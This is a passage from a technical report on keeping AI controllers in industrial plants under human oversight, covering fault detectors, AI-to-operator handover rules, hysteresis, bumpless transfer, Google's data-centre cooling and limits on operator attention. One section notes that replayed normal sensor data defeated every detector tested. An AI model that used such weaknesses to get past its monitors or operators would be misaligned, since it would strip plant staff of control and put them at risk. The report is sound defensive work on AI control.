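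They don't report how long detection took, and accuracy is a poor measure of delay. If a fault lasts 40 hours, a detector that notices it an hour late still classifies 97.5% of the faulty samples correctly. In that hour, a tank that started at its setpoint and rose 1% a minute would have overflowed. Their network for identifying which fault has occurred reached 99% accuracy, but it uses data from before and after each moment, so a live monitor would have to wait for the later readings.

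*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a small real distillation plant. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of faults that the detector flags). The average score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no method exceeded 0.718. The real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier, and feedback control hid some of the faults' effects. The real faults also took 10 to 60 minutes to develop, so an early alarm was bound to be less reliable than a late one. The paper also cites a finding that an untrained neural network can score above 0.93 on the simulator, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method detects faults well. *NoBOOM*, which presents a collection of real process data that includes a running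 BASF process, also states that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement for real data.

Precision would be lower still in everyday operation, because faults are rarer there than in Hartung and colleagues' test data, where they made up 25% to 41%. For example, if a detector flags half of all faulty minutes and 1% of healthy ones, 94% of its flags would be right when a quarter of the minutes are faulty, but only about one in 20 would be right when one minute in a thousand is faulty.

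Blakely compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on the sodium loop, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%. The detection figures here are for the second of four severity levels. Among classical methods such as T² and PCA, the best caught every affected sample in six of seven disturbances on the simulator. On the sodium loop, the best classical method did so in seven of nine, but its detection of an artificial flow oscillation fell from 100% to 6%. The neural networks did much worse on the real equipment, where they never caught more than 12% of the affected samples. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the false-alarm rate on new data could be higher than 0.1%.

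The two comparisons differ on which kind of detector is better. On Hartung and colleagues' real data, the best deep-learning methods averaged 0.624 and the best classical ones 0.562. However, they tested 26 deep methods against four classical ones and tuned each, which gave deep learning more chances at the top score. Blakely tested two neural networks, each with one fixed configuration. Neither result is conclusive, and a plant would do better to run a few detectors that measure different things. Neither comparison shows much about start-ups and shutdowns, because Hartung and colleagues removed them from their data and Blakely's record doesn't contain any.

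### Early warning at a refinery

Suppliers have begun to report forecasts from working plants. Honeywell (2025) says its Experion Operations Assistant forecast five potential events on a coking unit, which processes heavy oil, at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The forecasts came 12 minutes before the alarm on average. If the tank's level rises 1% a minute, it takes ten minutes to climb from the alarm at seven metres (70%) to the interlock at eight (80%), but the operator needs 13. A forecast 12 minutes before the alarm would give the operator 22 minutes.

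Some of the warnings may have been very short, though, because Honeywell gives only the average and not the spread. Lead times of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 30 minutes also average 12, and a 2-minute warning would still give the tank's operator one minute too little.

It also doesn't give the number of missed events or false warnings, so the five successes don't show how reliable the assistant is. If the unit had 20 such events during the pilot, the assistant predicted a quarter of them. If it also issued 45 false warnings, only one forecast in ten was right, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

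False warnings are hard to count once operators start acting on them. If the assistant forecasts an alarm, an operator slows the feed, and no alarm follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the operator may have prevented the alarm. A refinery could avoid this problem by first running the assistant for a few months with its forecasts logged but hidden from the control room.

### Warnings from AI agents on a power grid

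Power-grid researchers have tested whether an AI can warn a person that it is about to fail. The French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). In these competitions, AI agents run a simulated grid by switching lines and changing power stations' output. The 2021 competition also required agents to warn the operator when they had little confidence in their own actions (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

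A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because an operator needs time to study the problem but can't do much with a vague warning hours ahead. Each simulated week received a warning score:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The grid does not fail | 100 |
| It fails after a valid warning | 100 × (1 − \|35 − minutes of warning\| ÷ 25) × F |
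| It fails without a valid warning | −200 |

F was 1 if the agent named the correct region out of three and 0.67 otherwise. The warning score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. Each agent had an "attention budget" of at most three warnings, which refilled at 1.5 a day, so it couldn't warn constantly.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The agents also sent warnings before the other seven failures, but six came only ten minutes ahead and one came 75 minutes ahead. The winner planned at most 20 minutes ahead, which may be why it had difficulty warning 35 minutes ahead.

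The published scores fit a version of the formula that squares the timing term. If the scores were calculated that way, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right region. Marot and colleagues also found that the agents were weak at locating the problem.

False warnings reduced the budget but not the score directly. The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 over about 130 days of running the grid, and had eight failures. Some of the warnings that weren't followed by a failure may have come before trouble that the agent then fixed. No real operator took part, so the results can't show whether a person would have saved the grid in 35 minutes.

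A further experiment suggests that better agents are harder to supervise. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that sends a warning when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that took no action, but in only 10 for a capable agent. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised the counts to 21 and 13. The capable agent fixes the simple problems itself, so the remaining failures have more complicated causes. The same could happen in a plant as its AI improves. RTE (2023) kept operator alerts in the scoring for the 2023 competition.

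### When a false reading keeps the display green

All of these methods rely on sensors, so a false reading can defeat several at once. One fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. When the reading drops to 1.8 bar, the controller closes the gas vent to raise it. If the controller brought the reading back to 3.0 bar, the true pressure would be 4.2 bar. An interlock acts at 4.0 bar, and in the simulation it reads the true pressure. If it used the faulty sensor instead, it would read 2.8 bar when the true pressure reached 4.0 bar, and it would not act.

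Slow sensor drift is harder to detect than a sudden error, which makes the reading jump. Suppose the tank's gauge starts to read low, and the error grows by one percentage point every hour. The controller keeps the displayed level at 50% while the liquid rises, and after 30 hours the tank is at 80%. The error exceeds the 2% allowance for sensor error after only two hours. But because the reading stays at 50%, neither the limit check nor the rate check detects a problem, and the AI's inputs look familiar. Comparing the level with the flow meters might reveal the drift, but an error of 1% an hour could easily be within the meters' own inaccuracy. A second gauge that works on a different principle is a better safeguard.

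A frozen sensor can look healthier than a working one because healthy readings always carry some noise. In Blakely's test, a detector that scores how quickly readings change ranked frozen sensors as less suspicious than normal ones. PCA caught them easily because they had frozen far from their usual values. A sensor that freezes at a normal value, such as a gauge stuck at exactly five metres, would be much harder for PCA to catch, so the monitor should also flag readings that are too steady.

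Deliberate falsification is harder to detect. Blakely replaced live readings with a recording of earlier normal operation. The recording matched every normal pattern, so the best detector of each type caught none of it, on either the simulator or the sodium loop. One defence is for the controller to make small random valve movements and check that the readings respond to them, because recorded readings won't.

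The AI's own confidence doesn't protect against a false sensor reading, because the AI calculates it from the same readings. If a gauge falsely shows five metres and the feed looks familiar, a well-designed agent should be confident, even though it will be wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz's fixed rules treat a language model's diagnosis as an untrusted hypothesis that can't by itself be the evidence for an action. But the rules do accept plant records, which contain sensor measurements and so can also include false readings.

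The monitor can still usefully move the plant to yellow when an agent reports low confidence, though this will occasionally cause a needless handover. If an independent check has failed, the monitor should never keep the plant in green just because the agent reports high confidence.

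## Switching control from the AI to a fallback or an operator

When the zone monitor takes the tank out of the green zone, something other than the AI must take over the inlet valve within seconds. The plant therefore has to decide beforehand what takes over in each situation, how the valve should move during the switch, and when the AI may resume control.

Engineers can describe the switching of control as a state machine, a list of states and the permitted changes between them. The tank needs five states: green, awaiting approval, fallback control, manual control and red. The middle three are yellow. The fallback is the PID controller, and the level can rise by at most 1% a minute, so the green zone can extend to 75%, the limit calculated earlier for an automatic fallback.

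### The permitted changes

| Change | Trigger on the tank | Who or what can make it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green to awaiting approval | The AI proposes an action outside its authority, such as diverting the inflow | Zone monitor | The request expires and the inflow stays where it is |
| Awaiting approval to green | The operator accepts or refuses | Operator | Expiry counts as a refusal |
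| Green or awaiting approval to fallback | The level reaches 75%, the feed is unfamiliar, or the link to the AI fails | Zone monitor or operator | The fallback runs the valve and the alarm goes to a supervisor |
| Fallback to manual | The operator takes the valve | Operator | The fallback carries on |
| Manual to fallback | The operator hands the valve back | Operator | The valve stays where it is |
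| Any state to red | The level reaches 80% | Interlock, safety instrumented system or operator | Protection acts without waiting |
| Red to manual or fallback | Staff have found and fixed the cause | Operator | The feed pump stays off |
| Fallback to green | The level has been below 70% for 15 minutes, with a familiar feed and healthy sensors | Operator, once the monitor allows it | The fallback carries on |

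A lack of response never gives the AI authority. The monitor, the operator and the interlock can each take control from the AI, but only the operator can return it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. The existing rule-based controls ran each plant by default and accepted the AI's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch. AI control ended automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff could also end it if they were uncomfortable with the AI's recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

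Simplex designs often return control to the AI automatically. This suits the delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, which would be of little use if it needed a person after every swerve. In a plant, automatic return is reasonable when the switch to the fallback was caused by something outside the AI that has since passed, such as a brief slowdown in the next unit. It is less reasonable when the AI's own actions filled the tank, because the same policy will probably fill it again.

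One way to check is to let the AI calculate valve positions during the 15 minutes without applying them. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes this "shadow mode" as a stage before first deployment, in which the AI's decisions are logged and compared with those of the existing controls. If the AI would have opened the valve while the fallback was closing it, the operator has a good reason not to switch back to the AI.

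An approval request can become outdated before an operator responds. Suppose the AI asks to divert the inflow when the tank level is at 65% and rising by one percentage point a minute. If the operator accepts nine minutes later, the level is 74%, but the action was calculated for 65%. The monitor should repeat its checks when the operator accepts, and cancel the request if the level reaches 75% before then.

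Manual control has a different weakness. If the operator takes control of the valve and is then called to another problem, nothing adjusts it until the interlock acts. The plant could have the fallback take over again after a warning, but the operator may have left the valve alone on purpose, so the operator must be able to refuse easily.

### Hysteresis and dwell time

Suppose the AI handed control to the fallback at 75% and regained it as soon as the reading fell below 75%. With the level near 75%, ordinary noise in the gauge could switch the controller several times a minute. If the AI would set the valve to 62% and the fallback to 46%, the valve would move 16 points at each switch. This would wear out the valve, send surges through the feed line, and give the operator a stream of handover messages, much like what IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, calls a chattering alarm.

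Rapid switching can also make the process unstable. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020), switching between two controllers can destabilise a process even when each could steady it alone. Each controller may let the process swing a little before it settles, and badly timed switches can make each swing larger than the last.

Hysteresis prevents the noise problem by using different limits for leaving and returning. Alarm engineers call the gap a deadband, and EEMUA defines it as raising an alarm at one value and clearing it at another. exida's *Why Should I Use an Alarm Deadband* lists EEMUA's recommended settings, which include 2% for level, 5% for flow and 1% for temperature, and advises tuning them to the signal. The tank's five-point gap, from 75% down to 70%, is more than twice the 2% recommended for level. The wider gap is justified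 because changing controllers disturbs the process, unlike clearing an alarm.

When the boundary depends on several variables, the same idea works on the whole region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes the fallback's safe region as an ellipsoid, V(x) ≤ c, where V grows with distance from the normal operating point. Control returns to the AI only when:

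V(x) ≤ α · c, with α between 0 and 1

For the tank's level alone, V could be the squared distance from the 50% setpoint. The AI loses control 25 points away, where V is 625, and can regain it 20 points away, where V is 400. That makes α = 400 ÷ 625 = 0.64.

A gap can't stop slower swings that cross both limits. A minimum dwell time does this by keeping the fallback in charge for a set period. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* starts the period when the fallback takes over. After that, the AI may return if its next action would keep the robot in the safe region. The tank's rule is stricter, because the 15 minutes must be continuous and below 70%:

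| Time | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 75% | The fallback takes over |
| 14:08 | Falls below 70% | The 15 minutes start |
| 14:15 | 68% | The AI could return if the time ran from the takeover |
| 14:19 | 70.5% | The count stops |
| 14:21 | Falls below 70% | The 15 minutes start again |
| 14:36 | 64% | The operator may switch the AI back on |

The switch from the AI to the fallback should have no dwell time. If the AI had to wait at least 15 minutes after regaining control before handing it back, it could fill the tank from 65% to the interlock level before the fallback was allowed to act.

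Hysteresis and dwell time can make a fault repeat less often, but they don't fix it. If the AI drives the level from just under 70% to 75% in five minutes each time it regains control, the cycle could repeat nearly three times an hour. A sensible addition is to lock the AI out after its second loss of control in a shift, until an engineer has looked at the cause.

Dwell times also make some decisions harder. To protect the machines, each chiller in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants could turn on and off at most once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required predicting whether the others could carry the load for two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers.

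### Bumpless transfer

A fallback that starts from its own calculation may move the valve abruptly. Bumpless transfer avoids this by setting the fallback's integral term so that its first output matches the valve's present position. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the equation:

starting integral term = present output − gain × error

Suppose the feed becomes unfamiliar while the AI has the valve at 62%. The level is 47%, three points below the setpoint, and the fallback's gain is 2. (This equals the tank's earlier gain of 20 points per metre, since a metre is 10% of the tank.) The proportional term is 2 × 3 = 6, so the integral term must start at 62 − 6 = 56 to keep the valve at 62% when the fallback takes over. If the integral term stayed at 40 from the last time the fallback ran, the valve would jump to 46%.

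The handover can come at any moment, so the fallback must always be ready. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer with a Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controller* shows the usual method, in which the idle PID controller has an extra input that tracks the active controller's output. A fallback with no integral term can adjust its bias term instead. Engineers should check that this adjustment is switched on, because Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a setting that disables it.

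Bumpless transfer can be dangerous when the AI's last output is the problem. McMillan calls it a must for all loops, but he is discussing routine changes of mode. Suppose the AI has let the level reach 75% with the valve still at 62%. The error is −25 and the proportional term is −50, so bumpless transfer sets the integral term to 62 + 50 = 112. The fallback takes over smoothly but leaves the valve 62% open while the tank is filling.

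With an integral term of 56, the fallback would have closed the valve to 6% at once. If integral action moves the valve by 0.2 points a minute for each point of error and the level stays at 75%, the smooth version takes about 11 minutes to close it that far. The boundary calculation allowed two minutes for the fallback's action to take effect. The calculation of whether the fallback can recover the tank also assumed that the valve starts closing at full speed.

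The plant therefore needs two kinds of handover. If the feed is unfamiliar but the level is safe, the handover should be bumpless. When the level itself triggers the handover, the valve should close as fast as the recovery requires, even if that disturbs the upstream unit. McMillan suggests rate limits to slow a large change that would upset other loops. With a limit of 30 percentage points a minute, the valve would take just under two minutes to move from 62% to 6%.

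A common option called setpoint tracking causes similar trouble. It changes the setpoint to match the current reading when a loop returns to automatic. Brian Hrankowsky, the engineer whose question McMillan answers, estimates that 99% of the uses of "bumpless" he has seen include it. Setpoint tracking suits an operator who has just brought the level to where it should be. But in a handover with the level at 75%, it would make 75% the fallback's new setpoint.

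*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden changes by blending the two controllers' outputs. If the AI's output is 62% and the fallback's is 46%, equal weights give 54%. Blending is better suited to the return to green, because during a switch to the fallback it leaves an AI that has just failed a safety check in partial control of the valve. The AI has no integral term to reset on its return, but the limit on its delegated actions similarly prevents a sudden change. At five percentage points a minute, the AI would need 2.4 minutes to move the valve from 62% to 50%.

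### What the plant does while a person decides

An operator may need ten minutes to take over, and the process keeps changing while they do. In the meantime, the plant can hold the last output, run the fallback, reduce the load or move to a safe idle state.

The simplest fallback is to hold the AI's last output. Whether this is safe depends on what that output controls. If the AI sets only a tank's target level, the PID controller keeps moving the valve to maintain that level. If the AI moves the valve directly, holding its output freezes the valve, and nothing responds to a change in flow.

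Holding a valve in place is a particular problem on a tank because the level doesn't settle on its own. If the inflow adds 0.8% a minute and the outflow removes 0.6%, the level rises from 65% to the interlock in 75 minutes, or in less than 19 minutes if the outflow pump fails at the start. Holding the output is also unsafe when a reaction produces heat faster as it warms, when a batch step must end on time, or when the held output is the AI's mistake.

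Switching to the fallback is usually the best first response because the fallback keeps reacting to the process. It fails if it depends on the same broken part as the AI. For example, if foam makes a level gauge read too high, a PID controller that uses the gauge will drain the tank just as the AI would.

Reducing the load gives the operator more time but sacrifices some production. In the same tank, cutting the inflow by a quarter, to 0.6% a minute, stops the level from rising. The upstream unit has to be able to slow down too, or its own tank will start to fill.

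In a safe idle state, the equipment can wait indefinitely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that safe controllers typically carry out simple halt procedures or operations defined by classical control. For the tank, idling might mean stopping both pumps, which doesn't require a trustworthy level reading. Other processes have no convenient idle state. A distillation column has to go through a start-up after idling, and a data centre's cooling cannot stop while the servers are producing heat.

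These responses work best in sequence. The fallback takes over at once, and the plant cuts the feed if the time left before reaching the limit keeps shrinking. If the operator hasn't answered by the deadline, the plant goes to idle, as an unattended ship stops and holds position. If the level gauge has a fault, the plant should skip the fallback and go straight to idle, unless a second gauge is available.

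### What the operator needs to see

If the fallback can run the tank for hours, the handover needs only a note on the screen. If the level is still rising, the operator needs an alarm and a display that shows:

- what controls the valve now ("PID controller since 14:00");
- why the AI lost control, since a high level and an unfamiliar feed call for different responses;
- which limit comes first and how soon ("80% interlock in 5 minutes");
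- the valve's position and the AI's recent moves ("62%, opened from 48% in the past ten minutes");
- which sensors or equipment may be faulty;
- what the fallback is doing, and any fault it can't correct;
- what will happen without a response, and when ("feed pump stops at 14:05").

Commercial displays may emphasise other things. According to Sacra, a market-research firm, Phaidra sells AI control for data centres and other plants and gives operators dashboards with every AI action, confidence intervals and projected energy savings. The list of actions would help someone taking over, but projected savings would not help in the first minute. Sacra also reports that the system returns to the site's original controls if the network fails or sensors drift. That is a good response to a network failure, but the original controls may rely on the same drifting sensors.

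### Google's data-centre cooling

Google had put many of these ideas into regular use by 2018. Its first system, in 2016, only recommended changes, which operators checked and made by hand. The operators found this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the replacement, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of possible actions, and sent the data centre the permitted action with the lowest predicted use.

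Operators set the limits. Google deliberately kept the AI to a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some energy savings for safety. The AI could therefore break a limit before the servers were in danger, which left time for an automatic switch to a "neutral state". Gamble and Gao don't explain what that state was. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues used similar limits in a separate Google project on server-floor fans and valves. They kept each control within a range informed by past operation and capped how much it could change from one 30-second step to the next.

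Google's system also discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Luo and colleagues describe how their system, which grew out of Google's, did this. Ten neural networks predict the result of each action, and the controller adds the spread of their predictions (one standard deviation) to the average before comparing it with the limit. If the chilled water has a limit of 45°F, an action with an average prediction of 44°F passes with a spread of 0.5 degrees, which gives 44.5°F, but fails with a spread of 1.5 degrees, which gives 45.5°F. In 5% of its decisions, the controller explores by choosing among the actions that pass this test and favouring those whose energy use is uncertain but might be low.

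The cloud software then checked each chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's own control system checked it again against a separate set. The local check can catch a wrong command from the cloud software, but not a danger missing from both sets. Luo and colleagues found such constraints hard to write. Their controller had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and the facility managers had never had to state them so exactly. Some constraints conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action and returned the plant to its ordinary rules. The team then worked with Trane to relax them.

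Google's operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the site's ordinary rules. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer of control among the safeguards, along with constant communication between the cloud and the site. They don't report how often the system left AI control.

Google reported energy savings that grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, compared with past performance. Luo and colleagues ran a stricter comparison for three months at each of two sites, alternating daily between the AI and Trane's ordinary rules. They compared hours with similar weather and load, and left out the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. The AI saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These lower savings aren't evidence that Google's figures were inflated, because the buildings were different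 and Trane's rules had been tuned beforehand.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says that the industry's best-known benchmark is still the cut of up to 40% in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, and warns that such figures are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

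There is some doubt about what kind of AI Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it wasn't predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". This is fairly good evidence that Google's system used reinforcement learning, though the safeguards would work much the same with either method.

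## How well operators approve and take over

The green limit on the tank is based on the assumption that an operator can take over within ten minutes. That may be optimistic for someone who has spent months watching an AI run the valve. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic reasons for doubt long before plants used learned controllers. It argues that automating a process can make the operator's problems worse.

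### The tasks that automation leaves

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. In a tank, for example, the AI keeps the level steady when the feed is normal, and the operator handles foaming feed, stuck valves and false gauge readings. These are the hardest jobs, and the operator no longer gets practice from the easy ones.

When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the process settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and make the process swing. Physical skill fades without use, so Bainbridge concludes that an expert who has only been monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running. An out-of-practice operator might close the inlet valve too far, see the level drop and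 then open it too far, without knowing whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must rely on very little information. A single tank takes less time to understand than a whole plant, but ten minutes still looks short by comparison.

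Having an operator watch the AI in the green zone is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the process.

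*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three fields and found that the problems had persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Case studies cannot show how common the problems are. The power-grid competition offers some independent support, since the more capable agent's failures were harder to predict with a simple rule. Bainbridge expected something similar in plants, where the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

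### Taking over with and without AI advice

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) timed people taking over from a failed automatic controller. The 48 volunteers, mostly students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Of these, 23 worked from on-screen procedures. The other 25 also had an AI adviser that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do, but they still had to operate the controls themselves.

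The table gives average times for 21 people in each group. The paper prints no unit, but the figures are presumably seconds.

| Fault | Switch from automatic to manual, without and with AI | Make the correction, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A tank's automatic pressure control stops | 276 and 107 | 339 and 259 |
| The tank's main nitrogen supply fails | 267 and 63 | 361 and 155 |
| Temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section | 190 and 117 | 788 and 680 |

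The AI's advice clearly sped up the switch to manual for the first two faults and the correction for the second. The other differences could be due to chance. In the third fault, the operator's first remedy failed, and someone had to go out into the plant while the operator kept the reactor from overheating. Without the AI, the correction took 13 minutes on average. If the tank's operator needed that long, the green limit would drop from 75% to about 72%.

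Averages are a poor basis for that limit anyway, because about half the operators will be slower. With the AI's help, operators took an average of 107 seconds to switch to manual after the first fault, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds. A spread larger than the average usually means that a few people took far longer than the rest, and the boundary has to allow for them too.

The group with the AI was faster but understood the plant less well, scoring lower when Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted both groups to ask what was happening and what would happen next. Participants' own ratings of their awareness, given afterwards, did not differ significantly between the groups, so the people who had lost track may not have realised it. The paper suggests that people who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the situation.

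The paper also says the AI reduces workload, but the evidence is thin. Overall workload scores did not differ significantly between participants with and without the AI. Those with the AI reported less frustration and had slightly lower heart rates, though the heart rate difference was borderline.

This experiment probably understates how hard it is to take over from an AI in a plant. The participants knew they were in a test and had not sat through months of uneventful shifts, so the experiment could not measure the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. But most of the participants were students, and an experienced operator might have recognised the faults sooner.

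### Approving a proposal

An operator who takes over badly can see the level swinging, but gets no such signal at the time when approving a bad proposal, because the click is the same as for a good one.

Checking the AI's proposal properly can be almost impossible. If a plant uses a computer because it weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't redo the calculation before the deadline. Bainbridge thought operators could judge only whether a decision looked acceptable. Even that would be hard if the plant had installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job.

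Members of Mietkiewicz and colleagues' AI group did something close to approval, since they received a recommendation and decided whether to carry it out. But the experiment did not deliberately give them wrong advice, so it can't show how often people would accept it. During the second fault, the adviser first attributed the problem to a control valve and identified the failed nitrogen supply only when it re-evaluated the plant ten seconds later. Anyone who acted immediately would have been working from the wrong diagnosis.

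The adviser's design limits the damage when an operator approves its advice carelessly. A model based on the plant's physics first calculates a safe range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A learned agent then picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This safeguard works even if the operator accepts every recommendation, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis, because the physics model would then calculate the wrong range too.

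Other designs try to improve the operator's judgement. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "What If" display that would show the likely results of following the AI's advice. They also propose that operators use the ordinary procedures when there is time, and the AI's advice only when there isn't. Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. None of these proposals includes a measurement of how many more wrong recommendations operators would catch.

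A plant could measure how often its operators accept wrong proposals by mixing some into simulator sessions. Planting errors in the live system would be a mistake. Bainbridge warned that if engineers deliberately made a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it.

### How many alarms one person can handle

A request for approval takes up an operator's attention much as an alarm does. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says every alarm should have a defined response. A message that reads only "AI outside trained region" doesn't meet that standard, because the operator still has to work out what to do.

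IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the usual targets for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure, for one operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

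The first target is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process start to recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, operators with a poor alarm system are likely to abandon the alarms during an upset and look for the cause some other way.

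These targets are rules of thumb for judging an alarm system. An operator who receives ten alarms in ten minutes has one minute for each, a tenth of the time the first target allows, so the operator may be unable to deal with all ten even when the system meets the second target. The guidance also draws on the third edition of EEMUA's alarm guide, which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has since replaced.

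### Milford Haven, 1994

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how far a real upset can exceed those targets. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how an electrical storm disturbed several units, and staff tried to keep one running when they should have shut it down. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm.

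Two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the full investigation report. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the target maximum.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also criticises the maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. The screens wrongly showed the valve as open, so an operator with only one alarm could still have looked in the wrong place. A display that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have helped more.

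An AI controller could have made this kind of upset harder to manage. It would have received the same false valve position, and the storm would probably have taken several units outside its trained region at once. It would then have added handover messages to the other alarms when the operators had no time to read them.

If a plant relies on an operator's response to an alarm for more than a tenfold reduction in a risk, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes the alarm as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet stricter requirements.

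### Twenty units and one operator

Suppose one operator supervises 20 AI-controlled units. Each makes 0.3 requests an hour, and each request takes six minutes:

20 × 0.3 × 6 = 36 minutes of work an hour

Twenty units at 0.3 requests an hour make six requests an hour, or one every ten minutes. The AI's requests alone therefore use up the whole alarm target, leaving no room for alarms about failed pumps or high levels, even though the operator is busy only 60% of the time.

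The waits are tolerable as long as the requests are independent. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly six minutes to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of 4.5 minutes. If some take much longer than others, the average wait can double to nine minutes.

The operator can fall behind when a shared cause sends several tanks into yellow at once. Twenty tanks may use the same cooling water, power supply or feed, and a new supplier's foaming liquid could reach half of them within minutes. If ten tanks go into yellow together, the operator starts on the first immediately, the second waits six minutes, and the tenth waits 54 minutes. If the other ten keep making requests at their usual rate, the operator needs nearly an hour and a half to clear the backlog.

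The operator answers only the first of the ten within ten minutes, because the second isn't finished until 12 minutes have passed. Answering all ten in time would take ten operators, and no plant would keep that many on shift for a rare event.

A 54-minute wait does no harm if the fallback controller can hold the unit within its limits for an hour. The operator should start with the unit that has the least time left before it reaches a limit, which may not be the one whose request came first. But setting priorities helps only if some units can wait. If all ten have ten minutes left, the plant needs an automatic response for at least nine of them.

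### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

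In a timeline for California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that it detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and that its cars had no notable problems with them for some hours. Around 5 pm, the cars' requests to operators rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

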